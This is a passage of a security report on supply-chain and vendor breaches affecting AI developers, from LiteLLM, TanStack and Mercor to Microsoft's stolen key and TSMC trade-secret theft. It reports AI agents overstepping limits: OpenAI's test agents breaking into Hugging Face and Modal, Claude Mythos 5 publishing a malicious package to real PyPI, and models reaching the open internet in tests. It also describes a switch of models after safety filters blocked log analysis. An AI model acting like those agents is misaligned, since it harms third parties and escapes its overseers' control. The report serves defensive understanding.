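OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably did not get the certificate. It cited when the malicious code ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps, and other mitigating factors that it didn't name. These reasons suggest that the malicious code ran before the certificate entered the job. OpenAI published no times or logs, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

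OpenAI acted as if the certificate had been stolen. Before a Mac opens a downloaded program, it checks the developer's signature and whether Apple has notarised the program, meaning Apple has scanned it and found nothing malicious. OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop notarising anything signed with the old certificate. A fake signed with that certificate afterwards would carry a valid signature, but a Mac would still block it unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also checked every earlier notarisation and found none it didn't recognise. It gave users until 8 May to install newly signed versions, then revoked the old certificate.

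OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referred to an outside component by a floating tag instead of a commit hash, so the code behind the tag could change without OpenAI's approval. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes the installer skip packages released less than a chosen time ago. A one-day minimum would have blocked version 1.14.1. LiteLLM had made much the same mistake with Trivy a few days earlier, when its pipeline accepted a new version that nobody there had checked.

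### TanStack and two OpenAI employees

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. The attackers who altered it on 11 May got the project's own release pipeline to run their code, without stealing a maintainer's password or a stored publishing token. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes three weaknesses, all of which the attackers needed.

To propose a change to a GitHub project, an outsider edits a copy of it and sends the maintainers a pull request, which asks them to accept the change. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before running a newcomer's code. But TanStack's workflow for measuring how each pull request affected the size of its libraries used a setting that skips this approval. The workflow's author had seen the danger and limited what the workflow could alter, but the limit didn't cover the cache, which the workflow shared with the pipeline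 that published releases.

On the morning of 11 May, the attackers opened a pull request that they described as simplifying part of the code. When the size-measuring workflow built the changed version, it ran the attackers' code, which placed malicious files in the shared cache. Two minutes later the attackers removed every change from the pull request and closed it, so a maintainer who looked at it afterwards would have seen no changes.

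For almost eight hours nothing happened. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted a harmless fix from someone else, which started the release pipeline, and the pipeline loaded the malicious files from the cache. TanStack had already fixed the weakness through which LiteLLM lost its publishing credential in March. Its pipeline stored no permanent credential and instead obtained a short-lived token for each release. The malicious code read this token from the computer's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26, in two runs of the pipeline, it published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. npm accepted them as genuine TanStack releases because they came from the right pipeline with a valid token.

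An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack had no alarm of its own for unexpected releases. It couldn't delete most of the packages because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so it had to wait for npm to remove the files. At about 21:00 it began marking the malicious versions as unsafe, which warns people who install them but doesn't stop them. TanStack doesn't say when npm removed the files, but the malicious versions were available for more than an hour and a half, and perhaps for much longer.

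The code in the packages stole credentials and, like Shai-Hulud, spread by republishing other packages that its victim maintained. It was part of a campaign that the attackers call Mini Shai-Hulud. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that the campaign had been running since 29 April and that the security company Socket suspects TeamPCP, the group named in the Trivy malware.

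OpenAI published *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) two days after the attack. The malicious code had reached two employees' computers. From there, the attackers got into a limited number of internal source-code repositories that those employees could use. OpenAI says the attackers took some credentials from the repositories but no other information or code, and that it found no sign that anyone had used the credentials or got in again.

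Those repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI therefore replaced its certificates and told Mac users to update their programs, for the second time in five weeks. In April one workflow had endangered the certificate for Mac programs, and in May two ordinary employee accounts gave access to the certificates for all four operating systems. OpenAI doesn't explain why repositories that these employees could open held signing certificates.

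After the Axios compromise, OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum release age for packages, software that checks where new packages come from, and better protection for the credentials in its pipelines. It was doing this in phases, and the two computers did not have the new settings yet. OpenAI writes that the settings would have prevented the download. This is plausible for the minimum release age, since the malicious versions were only hours old, but less obvious for the origin check, because the packages really did come from TanStack's pipeline. OpenAI had known about the weakness for less than six weeks, which isn't long for changing every computer in a large company, but attackers could still target the computers that hadn't been updated.

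| Attack | Entry point | Time available | What the attackers reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | Publishing credential, exposed to a malicious version of the Trivy scanner | 2 h 32 min | Credentials on computers that installed it, including those of AI companies | An engineer whose laptop froze |
| Axios, 31 March | The lead maintainer's computer | 2 h 54 min (version 1.14.1) | OpenAI's signing workflow for Mac programs, among many others | Outside researchers, after about 40 minutes |
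| TanStack, 11 May | The release pipeline, through its cache | More than 1.5 h | Two OpenAI employees' computers, and internal source code | An outside researcher, after about half an hour |

Because these windows were so short, a company's exposure depended partly on luck. Only organisations whose systems fetched a fresh copy during those hours ran the malicious code. OpenAI's two disclosures are therefore poor evidence that its defences were worse than those of other developers, whose pipelines may have run at different times.

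### AI developers as suppliers, and later attacks

Mistral (2026), a French developer of AI models, found that the worm had also published malicious versions of its software development kits (SDKs) on the evening of the TanStack attack. Customers use these libraries to connect their own programs to Mistral's models. The company traced the malicious versions to one developer's computer and found no effect on its own infrastructure.

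The npm versions were available from 22:45 until 01:53, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735* (2026), but their malicious code was broken and did nothing. The malicious code in the PyPI version worked. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that it ran on Linux as soon as a program loaded the package, and that the uploader had bypassed Mistral's normal release pipeline. Within a few hours, the attack had spread from a website library to Mistral's customers.

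Mini Shai-Hulud eventually compromised more than 170 packages, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. A related wave in June used the settings files of AI programming assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, to run its code again later. SC Media also reports that during a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real PyPI, and 15 outside systems ran it in about an hour.

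The attacks continued through the autumn. In August a campaign called ChainDrop altered libraries with hundreds of millions of downloads, and Antipov (2026), in *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код*, called it the year's largest attack on open-source code. It was not aimed at AI in particular. Several others involved products that only people who build with AI would install:

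- In September, attackers altered MemOS, which gives language models and AI agents a long-term memory. Besides stealing credentials, one of the altered packages sent them the prompts that users typed, as SC Media reported in *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*. Any secret in a prompt was lost as well.
- On 8 October, researchers found a malicious version of the SDK for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in sealed-off environments. The seal was no help, because the code ran on the developer's own computer during installation. Researchers caught it after about 11 minutes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). If a victim cancelled a stolen GitHub token, the malware could in some circumstances wipe the victim's files, which punishes the standard response to a theft.
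- Later in October, attackers published malicious LiteLLM packages again. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the packages and to approve them. LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline after March, with separate environments and short-lived publishing credentials.

From 10 to 12 November, attackers planted malicious changes in 8,093 GitHub repositories. They were trying to steal cloud credentials and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, according to *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Such keys mostly belong to the AI companies' customers. A thief can use a model at the customer's expense, and perhaps see the customer's data, but doesn't get the model's weights.

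None of these reports describes the theft of a leading model's weights. The malware mostly collected credentials in bulk from whoever installed it, and a model's weights are too large to steal the same way. But attackers could use a developer's stolen credentials to start a slower operation, which a report about the malicious package would not cover.

### Attacks and losses that stay out of the reports

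Several of these attacks came to light because the attackers were careless. The malware in LiteLLM froze a laptop. The malware in TanStack made the project's tests fail, which TanStack counts as one of the ways it was lucky, since a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers. They also overrepresent attackers who infect thousands of strangers at once. An intelligence service that wanted one developer's secrets could write code that stayed inactive everywhere else, so far fewer people could notice it.

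Victims can also miss an attack because its traces are gone. In the November campaign, the attackers restored the altered projects once their code had run, in some cases after about 50 seconds, so an owner who checked the project the next day would have found nothing wrong.

Even a company that knows it was attacked may have no reason to tell anyone. OpenAI needed Mac users to update their programs and could hardly have asked them to without explaining why. But customers don't need to do anything after a theft of research notes or internal passwords, so a company could deal with one in private. If a developer published nothing about these attacks, outsiders can't tell whether it escaped them, failed to notice them or kept quiet.

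The reports that do appear come from companies that have customers to reassure. OpenAI begins its account of the TanStack attack by saying that it found no evidence of harm to user data, production systems or intellectual property. It discloses only further down that the attackers had entered internal source-code repositories and taken credentials. Both statements can be true, but the value of the first depends on the records investigators had. OpenAI doesn't describe those records, name the outside firm that helped it, or say how many repositories or credentials were involved. LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes may well be an honest mistake, but it also made the incident look smaller than it was.

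Reports written within days are also likely to miss what happens next. The Trivy team believed on 1 March that it had dealt with the February theft, but the attackers returned 18 days later using leftover credentials. On 11 May, the TanStack attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes software that monitors other companies' computer systems. Grafana Labs later faced a ransom incident, and its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* revisits what the company had believed in May. Mandiant began its own investigation there on 1 June, three weeks after the attack.

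## Case reports: breaches at cloud, data and model-hosting companies

When an attacker breaks into one of an AI developer's suppliers, such as a cloud operator or a data contractor, the evidence is on the supplier's machines. The developer depends on the supplier to notice the intrusion, keep records of it and tell its customers. By contrast, a developer that installs a malicious package can examine the computer that ran it.

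### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email from 22 organisations that used Microsoft's Exchange Online and from 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts. It links the group to the Chinese government.

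When someone logs in to an online service, the service checks the password and issues a token, a digital pass that the browser sends with each later request. Microsoft signs its tokens with a secret key, and its mail servers accept a token if the signature is valid. Anyone with the key can therefore make a token for another person's account without knowing the password or passing a two-factor check.

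Storm-0558 had a signing key from 2016 for Microsoft's consumer login system. The key shouldn't have worked on company and government mailboxes, because Microsoft manages those accounts in a separate system with its own keys. But customers had asked for a single place to look up the valid keys of both systems, and Microsoft provided one without properly updating the software that checked tokens. Exchange Online therefore accepted a token for a government mailbox that was signed with the consumer key. The key and this flaw together let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

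Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic system to alert staff that an old key was still in use.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to flag unusual entries. Few if any of the other victims had that licence. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later and asked for the records, but Microsoft had not collected the detailed log for customers who hadn't paid for it. Microsoft first suspected infected devices or stolen passwords. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and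 spent two days gathering victims' devices, which turned out to have nothing to do with the attack.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but had confirmed none of them when the board finished its review. In September 2023, Microsoft had said publicly that the group probably got the key from a file Windows saved after a crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file and told the board so in November, but it didn't correct the public statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

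Microsoft also suspects a connection with a 2021 intrusion in which Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. It has no direct evidence for this either. Robert Joyce, a board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had since seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security.

Storm-0558 had experience with this kind of target. The board cites links between the group and a 2011 breach of RSA, a security company, in which hackers stole the secrets behind login devices that tens of millions of people used.

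### Renting computers from a cloud company

Storm-0558 took email, not model weights, and Microsoft was confident that the group had used the key only on Exchange Online. However, the board found that the key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud applications and some other companies' programs that relied on Microsoft's login system. A developer that keeps its weights on rented machines similarly depends on the operator's login system to control access to the storage, so an attacker who can forge that system's tokens may not need to defeat the developer's own login procedures.

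A developer can reduce this risk by encrypting its stored weights with a key that the operator doesn't hold. An attacker with a forged token would then get a file they couldn't read. This doesn't protect weights in use, because the accelerators have to process them unencrypted. Confidential computing is meant to protect weights during processing, but the developer has to trust the company that makes the chips.

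The developer also needs detailed logs from the beginning. The Commerce Department switched on better logging after the breach, but this recorded only later activity. Someone has to read the logs too, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the mailbox log in detail. The State Department's rule drew on three years of experience with unusual access to its mailboxes.

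Microsoft is one of the richest companies in the world, so the case shows that an operator's size doesn't guarantee good security. Smaller operators aren't necessarily safer, though. The board compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies, and its findings don't extend to newer ones that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. These may benefit from having less old software to maintain, since Microsoft's consumer login system was more than 20 years old. But they have also had less time to find their mistakes, and they are growing quickly.

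A customer can't judge how secure each operator is by the number of security flaws it has published. According to the board, cloud companies don't always disclose a flaw if they can fix it without the customer doing anything. A new operator with no published flaws may have good software, or it may have fixed its flaws without disclosing them.

### Mixpanel and OpenAI's customer data

AI developers also give data to companies that have no part in building or running their models. Mixpanel sells analytics software that records how people use a website. OpenAI used Mixpanel's software on the site where programmers manage their accounts for its API, which lets their programs use OpenAI's models.

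In November 2025, attackers used a fraudulent text message to get into some of Mixpanel's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that they copied a dataset containing names, email addresses, approximate locations, account numbers and browser details. OpenAI says the attackers got no chats, passwords, payment details or keys to its service.

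Mixpanel detected the attack on 8 November, according to SiliconANGLE, or 9 November, according to OpenAI. It told OpenAI that it was investigating but didn't share the affected dataset until 25 November, so for more than two weeks the attacker had a list of OpenAI's customers that OpenAI could not examine. OpenAI made the breach public on 26 November.

The list was mainly useful for deceiving the people on it. A programmer who receives a message with their correct name and account number is more likely to believe it comes from OpenAI, and might enter a password or key on a fake login page. OpenAI warned its users about this risk. On 19 December it clarified that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, some of whom had only asked its help centre a question. It said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else, but did not say how many people were affected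 in total.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its other vendors and raised its requirements for all of them. Ending the contract could not recover the stolen data, and sending Mixpanel less data would have protected users better. A company can learn how people use its website without giving the analytics firm their names and email addresses. If OpenAI had sent a random number for each user and kept the matching list of names itself, the thieves would have learned little about anyone.

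### Mercor and the training data of three rivals

A data contractor needs to know much more about a developer's work. Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). To brief the specialists, Mercor has to know which skills a customer wants to improve and what it considers a good answer. A competitor could learn a lot from those instructions.

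Mercor confirmed a security breach in spring 2026. It said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the malicious release of LiteLLM that March, and that it had acted promptly and hired outside investigators. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

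The gang's larger claims are harder to assess. Nolan reports that it claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data, while The Record reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and samples can show that a gang has some data but not how much. It was also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, since a different group, TeamPCP, had been linked to the LiteLLM attack. Researchers at the security company Wiz thought the two groups had recently begun working together.

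Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The table separates what Mercor confirmed from what others alleged.

| Claim | Who made it | Mercor's public position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Thieves took up to four terabytes, including source code and database records | Lapsus$ | Did not answer questions about it |
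| The breach may have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects | Unconfirmed reports online | Not confirmed |
| The breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots | Plaintiffs in the lawsuits | Disputed the lawsuits' claims as speculative |

Mercor's customers reacted differently to the breach. Meta paused its work with Mercor, a Meta spokesperson confirmed. OpenAI kept its projects going while it checked whether the breach had exposed its own datasets, and said that its users' data was not affected, according to Benzinga. Anthropic declined to comment, according to an extract from the *Journal* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Each company would have given Mercor different material, and one that depended heavily on Mercor would have found it harder to stop, so these responses don't necessarily mean that Meta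 lost more than the others.

By July, Mercor had lost its business with Meta because of the breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Yet it was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the attack. Other customers' demand for training data may explain the increase. Still, a supplier whose value can double within months of a serious breach has less financial reason to prevent the next one.

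The Mercor case also shows how competitors can come to share a weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta work hard to keep their research secret from one another, but all three used a contractor that needed to know part of it. Specialists who can write good medical or legal training data are scarce, so a contractor that finds them for one developer is attractive to the others. A developer that replaces Mercor with a similar company may therefore still share a contractor with its rivals.

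### Mythos and the outside testers

Information stolen from Mercor may have helped outsiders gain access to an unreleased model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it to only about 40 organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

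The group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They still had to find the model online, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that they guessed its location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, from The Decoder, reports that, according to Bloomberg's source, the group had used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites and could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

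Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access went beyond that vendor or affected its own core systems, according to The Next Web. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, because someone can use a model through a contractor's account without breaking into the developer's own systems. Such access doesn't give them the weights, and the developer can cut it off. But Anthropic was relying on restricted access to keep Mythos from people who might misuse it, and if Bloomberg is right, that restriction failed on the first day.

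The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access. Screenshots can't show that nobody used the model for anything harmful, and the account of the Mercor data's role rests on what people told Bloomberg.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the approved companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. The formula for the risk from many suppliers also applies to people. In an invented example, if 2,000 people have access and each has an independent 0.1% chance of letting someone else in, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. This is why careful vetting of each person isn't enough when the group is large. Lindner also thought it likely that China already had access. He inferred this from how easily the forum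 had got in, but that isn't evidence that anyone in China did.

If the reports are accurate, the path to Mythos began with the security scanner Trivy. Attackers used Trivy to reach LiteLLM, and LiteLLM to reach Mercor. Data from Mercor then helped members of the forum use a testing contractor's credentials. This could have happened without anyone planning it from the start, because the people who altered Trivy collected whatever credentials they could find, and others later used what those credentials gave access to. Anthropic could have set conditions for Mercor and the testing contractor, since both worked for it, but it had much less influence over the free software that Mercor chose to run.

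Outside testers can also create risks by mistake. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four security tests in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A testing company that works for several developers could repeat one faulty set-up with each of them.

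### Hugging Face

AI developers use Hugging Face to download other people's models and to publish their own, so a breach there could affect them both as customers and as suppliers. In July 2026, intruders got into part of the company's internal infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. The company found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets, and it checked the software it publishes and found it clean. It was still investigating whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

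On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents, which it had been testing, were responsible (Fortune, 2026). The agents also gained access at Modal Labs, a newer cloud company that rents out computers for AI work, but did not compromise Modal's own infrastructure. An AI developer had thus endangered a supplier that its competitors also use.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, whereas Microsoft learned of Storm-0558 from a customer. Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an attack. To reconstruct the intrusion, the company had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of days.

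Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with other companies' commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending stolen credentials in the log to another supplier. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

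The company closed the flaw the intruders had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened its rules about what could run on its systems. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

Details that came out in August showed that the intruders had in fact reached five customer datasets, a database and some source-code repositories, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). They had also gained permission to change repositories, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released. Dubach argues that reports should state separately what intruders could read, what they could change and what reached the public. Readers told only that Hugging Face had released no altered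 software would not know that the intruders could have altered it.

Developers who had downloaded a model before July and kept its digital fingerprint could check whether the file on the site had changed. New customers had no earlier fingerprint to compare and had to rely on Hugging Face's own investigation. An intruder with enough control over a hosting site could replace both a model and the fingerprint displayed beside it, so a fingerprint is more useful if the model's maker also publishes it elsewhere.

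An earlier breach at Hugging Face, in 2024, involved Spaces, a service that runs customers' programs. The company suspected that outsiders had seen some of the credentials customers stored there. It cancelled some of those credentials and notified the people affected, but did not say how many there were, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

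In September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Nvidia can pay for better security than Hugging Face could alone, but joining the two companies' networks could also give an intruder in one a way into the other. The 2021 intrusion into Microsoft began this way, when Microsoft let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a device that Storm-0558 had already compromised.

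### What a developer can limit, and what it can't see

A developer has the most control before it gives a supplier anything. It can leave names out of the data it shares, as OpenAI could have done with Mixpanel, and delete a contractor's access when a project ends. It can also require permission for each model, so that someone who guesses an unreleased model's location still can't use it. These measures work even if the supplier's security is poor, because they reduce what a thief can find there.

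Dividing work among contractors is a less certain remedy. Suppose one contractor holds all the instructions for a developer's training data and has a 1% chance of a breach each year. If the developer splits the instructions equally among ten contractors with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 10%, but each breach exposes only a tenth of the material. The average amount exposed each year stays the same. Splitting is therefore worthwhile if the instructions are valuable mainly as a whole, but harmful if a competitor could learn nearly everything from a tenth of them.

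A developer can't look inside its supplier's systems. It can send questionnaires and ask for audits, but it mostly sees what the supplier knows and chooses to show. The Cyber Safety Review Board couldn't find out how Storm-0558 got Microsoft's signing key, even though it had the backing of the US government and, by its own account, the company's full cooperation. An ordinary customer would have less access and less time to investigate.

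Competitors that share a supplier have a common interest in its security, but each is likely to know only about its own dealings with it. If a contractor tells only one developer about a suspicious login, the others may keep sending it data. The board recommended that cloud companies include basic security logs at no extra charge and tell customers about incidents even when no law requires it. With such logs, more of Storm-0558's victims could have noticed the intrusion themselves, and the others could have seen afterwards what the group had read.

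## Case reports: espionage, theft and ransomware at chip companies

Attackers target chip companies for theft and extortion. A manufacturing recipe is valuable to a competitor or to a government that wants its own chip industry, and a factory that loses money every hour it is stopped is a tempting target for extortion. Chip companies hold few of an AI developer's secrets, and a foundry never sees the model weights that its chips will later process. But an attack can still harm the developer if it delays chip deliveries, or if something stolen from the chip company can be used against its customers.

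### The 2-nanometre case at TSMC

Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC as a yield engineer, trying to increase the share of manufactured chips that work. He then joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's subsidiary in Taiwan. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, sells TSMC etching machines, which cut circuit patterns into silicon. Chen wanted his new employer to supply more of the machines for TSMC's most advanced processes. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about etching for the 2-nanometre process, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Prosecutors said the information would let Tokyo Electron evaluate and improve its machines.

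Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan, describes how Chen got the files, drawing on the court's summary of the facts. In August 2023 Chen met Wu Ping-chun, a TSMC engineer, in a meeting room at the company's headquarters, where Wu opened a file on his work laptop and let Chen photograph it with his phone. In May 2025 another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, opened a file from home over a remote connection, and Chen photographed that as well. None of this required hacking. Software that looks for employees copying or emailing files can't detect a photograph of a screen. At most, it can record that someone with permission opened a document.

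TSMC's internal monitoring found "abnormal access" to confidential files by the engineers, and the company filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026). This was 23 months after the meeting at headquarters. Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people, and Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee (Fortune, 2025).

Prosecutors discovered a second theft only because they were investigating Tokyo Electron's subsidiary over the first and found more TSMC secrets in its cloud storage. Chen Li-ming then named his source, TSMC employee Chen Wei-chieh. From May 2024, Chen Wei-chieh had used an unsuspecting colleague's password to open sensitive files and sent photographs of them to Chen Li-ming. TSMC's records would presumably have shown the colleague's name instead of his. Lu Yi-yin, who worked at the subsidiary, deleted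 Chen Li-ming's photographs, but came forward after discovering that someone had recovered them.

Reports disagree about which technology the second theft involved. Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026) describes it as 14-nanometre technology, which is about a decade old. The court's ruling, as Domino Theory quotes it, is the better source, and it refers to the 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, the generation after the 2-nanometre one. The mistake may have come from the law, which protects manufacturing technology below 14 nanometres.

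That law, Taiwan's National Security Act, has since 2022 treated the theft of certain "national core key technologies" as a national security crime, with heavier penalties than for ordinary trade secrets. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its ruling on 27 April 2026.

| Defendant | Prosecutors' request | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, formerly of TSMC, then at Tokyo Electron's subsidiary | 14 years for the first theft, 7 for the second | 10 years |
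| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC | 8 years and 8 months | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun, TSMC | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping, TSMC | 7 years | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron's subsidiary | 1 year | 10 months, suspended |
| Tokyo Electron's subsidiary | Fines of NT$145 million in total | Fine of NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), suspended if it pays TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million |

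Wu and Ko got shorter sentences because they had confessed and TSMC had forgiven them in writing. The court convicted the subsidiary for failing to supervise Chen Li-ming. The subsidiary was the first company convicted under the amended act, and it told Reuters it would not appeal (Lee, 2026). On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

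The court applied a national security law, although the case as reported involves a salesman's ambition and no foreign government. TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its subsidiary. Tokyo Electron said neither it nor the subsidiary was involved as an organisation. Both statements may be true, but TSMC had already settled with Tokyo Electron and still needs its machines. It is also hard to be sure where photographs on a phone have gone.

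The secrets went to one of TSMC's suppliers. A supplier that adapts its machines to a customer's process has to learn a lot about that process, and it can win more business by learning more than it should. AI developers face a similar risk from the companies that design servers and data centres to their requirements.

ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has also lost secrets through its own staff. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a software company started by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had stolen ASML's trade secrets. ASML objected to press reports that called this Chinese espionage, and said the employees had acted to enrich themselves. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing confidential chipmaking information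 to Russia.

### Phishing by groups linked to China

Spies who have nobody inside a chip company can try to trick its staff by email, which is called phishing. Proofpoint, an American company that filters email for other organisations, sees many of these attempts. In July 2025 it published *Phish and Chips*, which describes campaigns against Taiwan's chip industry by several groups that it believes work for the Chinese state. Each group approached different people:

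- In October 2024, one group sent friendly, harmless messages to the legal staff of a chip company. Proofpoint thinks it meant to send malicious software once somebody replied.
- In March 2025, another group sent fake security warnings to a chip company that it had already targeted the previous November. The link led to a false login page that sat between the victim and the real one, so the group could capture the login as it happened.
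- In April and May, a third group approached analysts at large investment banks who specialise in Taiwanese chip companies. It posed as an investment firm that wanted to work with them.
- In May and June, a fourth group applied for jobs. It posed as a graduate student, wrote to recruiters from hacked accounts at Taiwanese universities, and attached what looked like a CV.

The job applications were well chosen because opening documents from strangers is part of a recruiter's job. Opening the file installed a program that gave the group remote control of the computer. One version received its commands through a Google Sheets spreadsheet, so its traffic could look like ordinary office traffic. Bank analysts were a less obvious choice, but they follow chip companies' plans and finances closely and may work on networks where nobody expects an attack aimed at the chip industry.

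Proofpoint had seen only occasional attacks of this kind on chip companies before March 2025. Mark Kelly, a researcher there, told The Japan Times (2025) that Proofpoint had never seen some of the targets attacked before. The campaigns coincided with tighter American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which give the Chinese government a stronger reason to want the technology.

Proofpoint's count, however, covers only email attacks. Proofpoint notes that many established Chinese groups have moved to other methods, such as breaking into the devices that connect a company's network to the internet, so the new groups in its records may be the less experienced ones. One of them made typing errors in its commands and used a crude program that treated a greeting from its own server as an instruction. Proofpoint doesn't report that any of the groups stole a chip design.

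The case for blaming the Chinese state is circumstantial and rests on what the targets have in common and on the attackers' tools and servers. The group that applied for jobs used a program called Voldemort, which Proofpoint had previously seen used only by TA415, an established Chinese state group also known as APT41. TA415 had also written to Taiwanese chip companies from hacked university accounts. But the new group differed from TA415 in how it hid its other malicious program and how it ran its servers. Because of these differences, and because Chinese groups often share tools, Proofpoint treated the two as separate. It also found that a server used by the group posing as an investment firm had a security certificate linked to several Chinese state groups, but could not determine whether this came from shared software or shared suppliers.

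The Chinese government denies involvement and says it opposes all cyberattacks. Proofpoint published the addresses and file fingerprints it had found, so other security companies can check whether the same attackers contacted their own customers. Such checks can confirm that the campaigns happened and show which ones are linked, but not who ordered them.

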